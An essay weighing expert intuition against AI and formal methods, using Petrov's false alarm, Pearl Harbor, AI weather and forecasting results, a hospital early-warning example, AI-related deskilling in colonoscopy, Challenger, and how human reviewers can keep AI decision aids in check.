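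The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A posthumous honor for the man who saved the world* (2018) credits Petrov with ignoring algorithms and following his gut instinct. In an account held by the National Security Archive, he told The Washington Post, "I had a funny feeling in my gut", but he also explained that people don't start a war with only five missiles.

Petrov had other reasons to doubt the alert. According to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov the man who saved the world dies at 77* (2017), he had been taught to expect an all-out attack, and he did not completely trust the warning system, which was fairly new. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he says radar operators told him they had seen no missiles. The alert also struck him as suspiciously clear. The system rated its reliability "highest", although a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that a target could pass them in the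 circumstances.

The missing radar confirmation was weak evidence at first, because the radar could detect missiles only well after a launch (Los Angeles Times, *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50*, 2015). But Petrov knew the radar was more reliable than the satellites, and sunlight on clouds would not have caused a false alarm on radar in the same way.

The number of missiles was probably better evidence. If, for example, an American first strike had a one-in-50 chance of starting with as few as five missiles, while half of all malfunctions would show that few, then seeing only five would divide the odds of a real attack by 25. Petrov's best reason was therefore not tacit, since a programmer who had thought of it in advance could have written it into the system.

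He may still have had the feeling first and found the reasons afterwards. He kept silent about the incident for ten years, and people can remember a decision as more reasoned than it was. But he does not describe a strong intuition that the alarm was false. He told the Associated Press in 2015 that he had been "only 50/50", and the BBC that he was never sure. He also said that he had no time to think about starting a world war and just had to decide how reliable the computer's information was. "Gut feeling" fairly describes how he made up his mind when the evidence was inconclusive, though not the evidence itself.

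People also disagree about how much depended on him. The BBC says that Soviet retaliation would have been almost certain in the political climate of 1983. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and expert on Russia's nuclear forces, told the Associated Press that Soviet leaders would have waited for the radar in any case.

### Hindsight and Pearl Harbor

Petrov's decision is famous, unlike those of officers who correctly dismissed ordinary glitches, because the alarm could have led to a nuclear war. If an officer had wrongly dismissed a real attack, there might have been nobody left to report it. To judge whether Petrov had a special ability, we would need a record of how he assessed every alarm, including real ones, and no such record could exist because the attack never came.

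*Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962) examines why Japan's attack in December 1941 caught the United States unprepared, even though American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes. The messages that pointed to Pearl Harbor are easy to pick out in hindsight, but as History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* summarises her argument, other intelligence pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, and earlier warnings that came to nothing had lowered America's guard. Wohlstetter called this mass of incomplete and conflicting information "noise". If one analyst had felt sure about Pearl Harbor and another just as sure about Panama, the first would now seem to have had remarkable intuition, and we would probably never hear about the second.

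American planners also struggled to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. Petrov's argument about the five missiles was similar. He and the planners both reasoned that a sensible enemy would not attack so foolishly, which was right in 1983 but wrong in 1941. Yuan cites research suggesting that organisations miss weak signals that conflict with their assumptions. That fits Pearl Harbor, but Petrov's assumption about how wars start helped him reach the right answer.

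Waiting for better evidence is also risky. The economist Thomas Schelling observes in a foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on strategic surprise* (2018), that people often fail to act until they are certain that the crisis has come, "which is usually too late". *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats the analyst as choosing between raising the alarm now and waiting to learn more. The right choice depends on how likely an attack was to begin with, whether the signals are independent, and how quickly the crisis is developing. A 5% chance of an attack may be enough to justify putting pilots on alert, but it is far too low to justify launching a missile.

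### Weather that has never happened before

Weather forecasters can count hits and false alarms even for unprecedented events, because many places break a record every year. AI weather models learn from a few decades of past weather, so one might expect them to fail on record-breaking weather. Zhang and colleagues seemed to confirm this in 2026, when they found that three AI models underestimated how often places broke their records and by how much, and did worse than a leading physics-based model.

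Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, reply that the comparison was partly unfair. Each of the three models gave a single forecast, which tends towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a forecaster correctly says on 100 days that the temperature will be 38 degrees on average, with a standard deviation of three degrees. On about five of those days it will reach 43 or more. Someone who looks only at those five days will conclude that the forecaster badly underestimates extreme heat, although the forecasts of the average were correct. People make a similar mistake when they judge warnings by studying only the disasters that happened.

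Van Velthoven and colleagues instead tested four AI systems that forecast a range of outcomes. They compared these systems with the main European physics-based system, which also forecasts a range. The forecasts covered temperatures and winds over land in 2022, two to ten days ahead. The scores included cases where no record was broken, so a system could not do well by always predicting records.

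The AI systems did better than the physics-based system on record heat and cold at almost every lead time. For heat, their advantage grew as records were broken by wider margins, partly because the physics-based system predicted too many extreme records. For wind, their advantage shrank for more extreme records and at longer lead times. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) also found that AI systems of this kind missed far fewer heat records, but it does not rule out that they have trouble going beyond their training data.

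Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined single forecasts for 2020 and found that changing only the dataset they treated as the truth could reverse the ranking of the models. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) likewise examines how researchers' choices can lead to conflicting results.

These results show that a machine can learn to predict some events that have never happened before. But each record was new only for a particular place and month, and the systems may have learned from similar heat elsewhere. A surprise attack or a financial crisis may have no such close precedent. The AI systems were also tested against a physics-based model, so the results do not show how either would compare with an experienced forecaster's hunch.

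### Checking whether weak signals came true

Governments and companies also use horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of changes that may matter later. Many of these signs are outside academic journals, in reports and other documents that are far too numerous for people to read. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (2025) describes open-source tools, then still in development, for every stage of a scan. *C-Unseen* (2026) uses language models to look for weak signals in a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, as it changes over time.

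Building such a tool is much easier than showing that it works. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *BackTrend* that researchers usually judge automated methods by case studies or indirect measures of trends, because they rarely have a verified list of early signs to compare with the results. Reports by human experts can't serve as that list, because they usually name broad themes, such as "AI in healthcare", that could hardly turn out to be wrong.

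Zhou and colleagues tried to make such a list by working backwards. They took 25 topics in AI that were well established by 2024, such as large language models, and searched papers from 2019 to 2023 for ideas that had started small and grown. Two of the researchers checked the 125 candidates that passed the automatic tests and kept 66. One of these was letting a language model look things up before it answers. The researchers then gave seven AI systems the name of each established topic and asked them to suggest its early signs, using only sources from before 2024.

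The systems did badly, and the best scored 10.1% on F1, which combines the share of suggestions that were right with the share of early signs found. No system's first ten suggestions covered more than 18.5% of the early signs. The suggestions were often plausible but too broad or slightly off topic. More searching helped up to a point.

These scores are hard to interpret as a measure of foresight. The task was easier than real horizon scanning because the systems already knew which topics had become important, and at least one of them, GPT-5.4, had almost certainly also learned from text written after 2023. On the other hand, a system got no credit for a good suggestion that was missing from the list. The list is also somewhat uncertain. For the early years, Zhou and colleagues counted papers whose abstracts mentioned an idea, but for 2024 they counted papers that cited any of the early ones.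 They switched methods because ideas often change their names, but the switch may account for some of the apparent growth.

The benchmark also provides little information about false alarms in ordinary use, where most faint signs turn out not to matter. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (2025) distinguishes noise, which is random variation or a fault in the data, from a "blip", a real change that soon passes and has little significance. A better sensor would remove some of the noise but none of the blips. When the researchers asked Microsoft's Copilot whether conjunctivitis in cattle was a weak signal of a threat to human health, its response treated the report as clearly a signal but did not directly address whether it was a weak one. To find out whether such a tool is useful, a health agency would have to record all the tool's warnings and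 check them a few years later.

### AI against the best human forecasters

Forecasting tournaments do keep such records. Participants give probabilities for events that will soon happen or not, so nobody can remember only the successes. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has compared a team of ten professional human forecasters with a team of the best AI systems, or "bots", in six tournaments. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question, where a negative score means that the people did better:

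| Tournament | Bot team's score against people | Statistically clear win for people |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

By summer 2026 the gap was far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935), though the four highest-scoring individuals were still people. Metaculus reports that in the spring tournament, people did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numerical questions and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, but there were too few of each type to conclude much.

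The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that bots also took first, second and fifth place in a separate competition, the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup. The people they beat were not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a similar result on another benchmark in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all came from a single round in 2024, in which people worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. The institute had acknowledged that the human baseline was old and planned a new round for the autumn.

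For half the benchmark's questions, forecasters could see a recent prediction from a betting market or forecasting website. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 sets of forecasts with those predictions. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate, and none was reliably more accurate after Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters and the leading AI system came closest. A good score on these questions may therefore owe a lot to a crowd's earlier judgement.

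The Metaculus results are better evidence of the bots' own ability, since the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. The results also suggest that forecasters need less tacit knowledge than one might think. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company says he believes language models lack the sense of how things tend to go that people get from living. But he now thinks this lack matters less than he once did, because people often use judgement in place of research they have no time to do. An AI system can do that research, as when one read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia.

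*AI forecasting in 2026* reports a survey of prize-winning bot makers in which 40% of the top 15 said their bots calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the bottom half. This probably fits Meehl's view, but the survey is small, and better developers may do many other things differently.

### Questions on which forecasters remain untested

Most tournament questions are resolved within a few months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists several kinds of question on which AI systems are weaker or less tested. One is the conditional forecast, such as the chance of a stock market crash if a particular party wins an election. About a year before the article, AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought they still trailed the best human forecasters.

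Both human and machine forecasters have underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that Metaculus forecasters had also given a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer cup, and one did. Two such misses prove little, since unlikely things do happen, but forecasters have underestimated AI repeatedly. They usually start from how often something has happened before, which works badly when change is accelerating.

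Long-term forecasts have a similar problem. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) points out that forecasters get little feedback on questions that take decades to resolve. They may also pick up habits from short-term questions, such as expecting slow change, that mislead them over longer periods. A forecaster at an AI company told the Hindustan Times that people still have an advantage over periods of years, but nobody has tested this rigorously.

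Tournaments can hardly test forecasts of very rare events. If all 99 questions in the spring tournament had been about independent one-in-10,000 events, there would have been a 99% chance that none of them happened. A forecaster who answered "impossible" every time would then have had a perfect score. Even someone who gave each event a 1% chance, a hundred times too high, would have scored only 0.0001 worse per question on the Brier score. People and bots did about equally well on ordinary questions, but that is very weak evidence about which of them would better foresee a nuclear accident or a new pandemic.

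Tournament organisers also choose the questions. Schelling listed "the contingencies that occur to no one" among the causes of surprise, and a forecaster cannot give a probability for a question nobody has thought to ask. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says that the most advanced systems can now write their own questions about the future. Researchers could compare people and AI systems at this by asking both, each January, to list the 100 questions they think most worth asking, with a probability for each. A year later, judges who had not seen the lists could name the year's biggest surprises, and the researchers could count how many each list had covered and how many of its other warnings had not come true.

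## What would be lost if the capture fails, and if it succeeds

AI systems already do better than many experts on average, so organisations will often hand decisions to them before anyone knows whether they have captured everything the experts noticed. Anything they miss then stops affecting the decisions. The loss may be very small or large, and a hospital, for example, could estimate which.

### Estimating the loss

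Suppose 200 patients deteriorate in a hospital each year. For one year, the hospital runs a warning model in the background, where nobody can see its alarms, and asks nurses to record which patients worry them. It then counts how many of the 200 patients each had picked out:

| | Nurse worried | Nurse not worried |
|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alarm | 90 | 60 |
| Model did not | 30 | 20 |

The model caught 150 patients, the nurses caught 120, and together they caught 180. A hospital that could have only one of them should choose the model.

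The hospital now switches the model on. Nurses can still call a doctor about a patient the model has not flagged, but doctors turn down 80% of those calls. If an early visit saves the life of one deteriorating patient in 20, the yearly loss is

patients only the nurses caught × share of calls turned down × chance that a visit saves a life

= 30 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 1.2 deaths.

The first number is what the nurses add beyond the model, which can't be inferred from their overall accuracy. If they had caught only five patients the model missed, the loss would be about one death every five years. In some fields, people may well add little. For example, one radiologist's half-second impression raised a cancer detection program's AUC by only about 3% on average.

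Turning down these calls also saves doctors' time. Suppose the nurses would have called about another 600 patients whom the model did not flag and who stayed well. Doctors then avoid 480 needless visits, along with 24 useful ones. At 20 minutes a visit, they save 420 visits, or 140 hours, for each death. Most hospitals would probably think a life worth 140 hours of a doctor's time, but they might not if the nurses raised a hundred times as many false alarms.

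The model also catches 60 patients the nurses missed. Even if doctors ignored the nurses, the hospital would catch 30 more patients than when it relied on nurses alone. It could truthfully report that the model had saved lives, while still losing patients it could have saved by using both the model and the nurses' judgment.

Nurses would do more harm if they could cancel the model's alarms. If they cancelled half the alarms about those 60 patients, 30 people would miss an early visit, as many as could gain one from the nurses' extra calls. Nurses also rate similar patients differently from one shift to the next, so some of these cancellations would be arbitrary. It therefore makes sense to make it easier for nurses to add a visit because they are worried than to cancel one because they aren't, unless false alarms are so common that staff have begun to ignore every alarm.

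The real loss could be smaller than 1.2 deaths if doctors can tell which worries are well founded. It could be larger if they mostly turn down nurses who can't explain their worry, because those nurses may be responding to what the chart leaves out. The chance that a visit saves a life is the hardest number to estimate, and estimating it would probably take a trial. The loss may also become harder to see over time, because a nurse whose calls doctors keep turning down will probably stop making them, and the records will then show fewer disagreements.

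### Whether experts lose skills they stop using

The calculation assumes that nurses will keep noticing those 30 patients. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that tacit knowledge disappears if nobody practises it, even when the documents survive. They had studied nuclear weapons design and thought that after a long enough break people would have to reinvent part of it.

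*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that AI can erode a medical skill. The researchers studied 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced a program that marks suspected growths on the screen, which they used on some days and not on others. The researchers compared the three months before this change with about three months afterwards.

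| | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the program arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, on days without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, on days with it | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the program's help, the doctors' detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. With the program's help, the doctors did no better than before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of such programs by comparing them with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

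In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London offers another explanation. The number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the program arrived, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. However, the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less. The suspension may still have changed which patients they saw.

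Osmani also doubts that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits. A letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), which has the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, describes a similar possibility as "skill reallocation". For example, doctors who rely on the program to spot growths may concentrate more on exposing the whole bowel wall, a shift that is harmless as long as the program is on.

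Some of the fall may also have been chance. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, as one would expect if their previous three months had been unusually good. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, hardly changed. Budzyń and two of his co-authors call the study hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters about it.

A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterward. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

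Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect fades once the AI is removed. The two studies also counted different things. The Polish doctors may have begun to overlook mainly small adenomas. That would fit the steady number of advanced adenomas, and the Norwegian trial would have missed such a change.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports a three-year study at one Japanese centre that had the program in half its rooms. The study also found no decline in unaided detection. Doctors who started with high detection rates seemed to improve in the rooms without the program. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers say these doctors may have learned from the program, but over three years they might have improved anyway.

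Experienced doctors may therefore look less carefully while they are used to having help, but there is little evidence that they lose the ability within a year or so. Longer reliance could be worse. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

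### Skills that beginners never acquire

Experienced nurses learned to recognise deterioration by deciding which patients to worry about and finding out what happened to them. If a model always raises the alarm first, new nurses get less of the practice and feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition.

In an Anthropic experiment described in Scientific American, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz about what they had learned, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was especially large on questions about finding errors in code, the skill an engineer needs to check an AI system's work. The quiz came straight after a single task, so it does not show how much the engineers would have learned over a year.

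AI assistance doesn't always leave beginners worse off. The Norwegian trial included seven less experienced doctors, whose detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the program and was 36.3% after they stopped using it. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, the final rate was neither better nor worse than the first. Three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

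The gains from AI may reduce the opportunity to practise. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women in which AI support raised the number of cancers found by mammography from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. Few patients would want to give up the extra detection, but if screening takes that much less reading, trainees will have fewer mammograms to learn from unless hospitals set some aside for them.

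Such a loss could take decades to appear. If a hospital stopped letting new nurses make their own judgements, it would still have experienced nurses for many years, and they could train others if the hospital reversed the policy. Once those experienced nurses had retired, the hospital might have nobody left to teach the skill.

### Worries without numbers

Experts can keep a skill but lose influence if the people in charge accept only what can be stated or measured. The political scientist James C. Scott argues broadly against this habit in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He describes German foresters who replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, which officials could easily count and sell. The first generation of trees grew very well, but later ones grew badly because the foresters had removed much of the variety that kept the soil healthy.

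Scott argues that people who live and work in one place acquire practical knowledge, which he calls *mētis*, and that official plans depend on it without acknowledging it. When workers protest by following every rule to the letter, for example, production slows or stops. The rules had worked only because workers knew when to depart from them. Scott chose schemes that went badly wrong, so his book does not show how often local knowledge is better than a formal plan.

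The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had a worry they could explain but not quantify. The forecast for the morning of 28 January 1986 was about 26°F (−3°C), and they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the rockets' joints would be too stiff to close a gap in time. After the coldest earlier launch, with the O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the engineer Roger Boisjoly had seen jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that hot gas had passed the first seal.

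Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he was asked during a telephone conference to quantify his concern. He replied that he couldn't, but that he knew the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked during a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly said the leak in the cold had been much worse.

Thiokol recommended against launching the space shuttle Challenger below 53°F. A NASA official said he was appalled, and after half an hour of private discussion Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

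Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, told the commission that he and his colleagues had found themselves trying to prove that the rocket would not work, and that they could not do so. Normally they had to show that it was ready to fly. Boisjoly says in *Telecon Meeting* that under NASA's own rules, a manager's remark that the data were inconclusive should have been enough to stop the launch.

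NASA could have decided whether to delay the Challenger launch without an exact estimate of the risk. If losing a shuttle and its crew is at least a thousand times as bad as a delay, an extra risk of more than one in a thousand justifies waiting. Boisjoly could not have said whether the cold added a risk of 1% or 20%, but either would have been far above that threshold.

The engineers' judgement was sound, but a better analysis might also have made them more persuasive. They had compared only the launches in which an O-ring was damaged, and these had occurred in both warm and cold weather. When investigators later included the launches without damage, they found that heat or gas had affected O-rings in all four launches at 63°F or below, but in only three of 20 at 66°F or above.

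Formal reviews had already made the danger look smaller. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after NASA lost a second shuttle, explains that engineers and managers treated each safe return as evidence that the damage was tolerable. They first took the blackened joint from the cold launch as a strong warning, then reclassified it as a weak one, partly because such cold was unlikely to return to Florida. Boisjoly himself had been comfortable with flying at ordinary temperatures.

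The engineers' warning stands out in hindsight, as the messages about Pearl Harbor did. The board notes that engineers expected many anomalies on every mission, so NASA could not have cancelled a launch for each one.

### Why people should sometimes have to give reasons

An unexplained worry can also be a prejudice. Suppose a landlord turns down a tenant because he has a bad feeling about her. He may have noticed something real, or he may dislike her accent, and he will probably feel equally sure in both cases. If he has to give a reason, such as a low income, she can show him her payslips, but she can't dispute a feeling he doesn't explain.

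The law sometimes requires explicit reasons. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the US Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who stops and searches someone in the street must be able to point to specific facts, and that a hunch is not enough. This rule will sometimes prevent a skilled officer from acting on a correct intuition, but it also protects many people from officers whose intuitions are only bias.

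Requiring people to give a reason for their hunches only partly protects against prejudice, because a prejudiced person can invent a respectable one. An organisation can also compare hunches with what happened later, and check whether they were wrong more often about some groups than others. That works for nurses, but not for a landlord, who never learns whether the applicants he rejected would have paid their rent.

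The nurse's worry also has milder consequences than the officer's hunch, because it leads to a doctor's visit rather than a search. It is reasonable to let people act on an unexplained worry when the action is meant to help and imposes little on anyone, and to demand reasons before they restrict someone's freedom or take away their job. Even so, the hospital should check which patients get the extra visits, because a nurse may worry less about patients she finds it harder to talk to.

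### If the capture succeeds

A machine that learned to sense what experts sense would create different problems. Yuan wants to record experts' tacit signals over months or years, but warns that an employer could use the same system to monitor workers' mental states and emotional engagement. The system would have to interpret behaviour such as hesitation or a change of tone, and its interpretations would not be neutral.

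Suppose a system detects that a designer has started hesitating in meetings and reports that she may be losing confidence in the project. She may be tired, or thinking more carefully than her colleagues. If her manager treats the report as a measurement, the designer has to disprove a claim about her own mind. Yuan therefore wants rules about who can see such interpretations, what they can be used for, how workers can challenge them, and which kinds of monitoring are unacceptable.

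Monitoring could also ruin the signal. CONCERN, for instance, depends on nurses choosing to make extra checks. If managers used those checks to rate nurses' performance, nurses might do more of them just to look diligent, and the checks would no longer show which patients worried them.

Yuan's second warning is that professionals who rely on a system's interpretations may get fewer chances to develop their own judgement. This would eventually weaken her proposed system too, because it needs experts to confirm or reject what it finds. A model trained on today's nurses may work well until a new drug changes how deteriorating patients look. If the next generation of nurses has learned only to read the model's alarms, nobody may notice that the alarms have become less accurate.

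A learned model may also be no better than the expert at explaining its judgements. When a nurse can't say why she is worried, a doctor can ask another nurse to look at the patient. But if every hospital uses the same model, a second hospital will get the same answer. Someone who disagrees needs another way to challenge it, such as a record of the model's past errors or a test of whether changing one fact changes the answer. Either could reveal a mistake even if no one can explain the model's judgement.

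### What is left for a human reviewer

Human oversight can catch such mistakes only if the reviewer can form an impression that differs from the machine's. In the hospital example, the nurses recorded their worries without seeing the model's alarms, which is why they caught 30 of the 50 patients it missed. If nurses see that the model has not flagged a patient and stop looking for signs of trouble, that number will fall towards zero, even though a person still reviews every case.

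In the Science Media Centre's collection of reactions to the Polish study, Allan Tucker of Brunel University says this could happen because people put less effort into their own decisions once an AI system is there, or because they feel pressure to agree with it. A doctor who overrules the system and turns out to be wrong has to defend her decision, so agreeing may seem safer even when she has doubts.

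Sánchez cites experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when AI suggestions were wrong. Wrong advice misled even doctors who had trained in how AI works, so warning doctors that the system makes mistakes is evidently not enough. The studies were small or simulated and do not show how often this happens in ordinary practice.

Reviewers can also make a good system worse. Sánchez reviews a trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors evidently left much of the model's ability unused. An organisation that wants useful oversight has to find out when its reviewers tend to be right to disagree with the system, because encouraging them to disagree more often could lower accuracy.

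van de Sande and colleagues argue that meaningful human control requires staff who can recognise when the automation is misleading them. They recommend measuring doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling periods of practice with it switched off. This would also prepare staff for a cyberattack or a computer failure. But if the program helps, switching it off during real colonoscopies means that some patients get a worse examination. Simulations avoid this problem, and van de Sande and colleagues suggest them as an alternative.

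The hospital could also keep the system on but show its answer later. Sánchez recommends that doctors form their own hypotheses before consulting it, then investigate any disagreement. For a weak signal, the nurse might need only a few seconds to enter a score from 0 to 4 before she sees the model's alarm. The hospital would then have a record of what she noticed on her own, and could use later outcomes to check whether she still caught patients the model missed.
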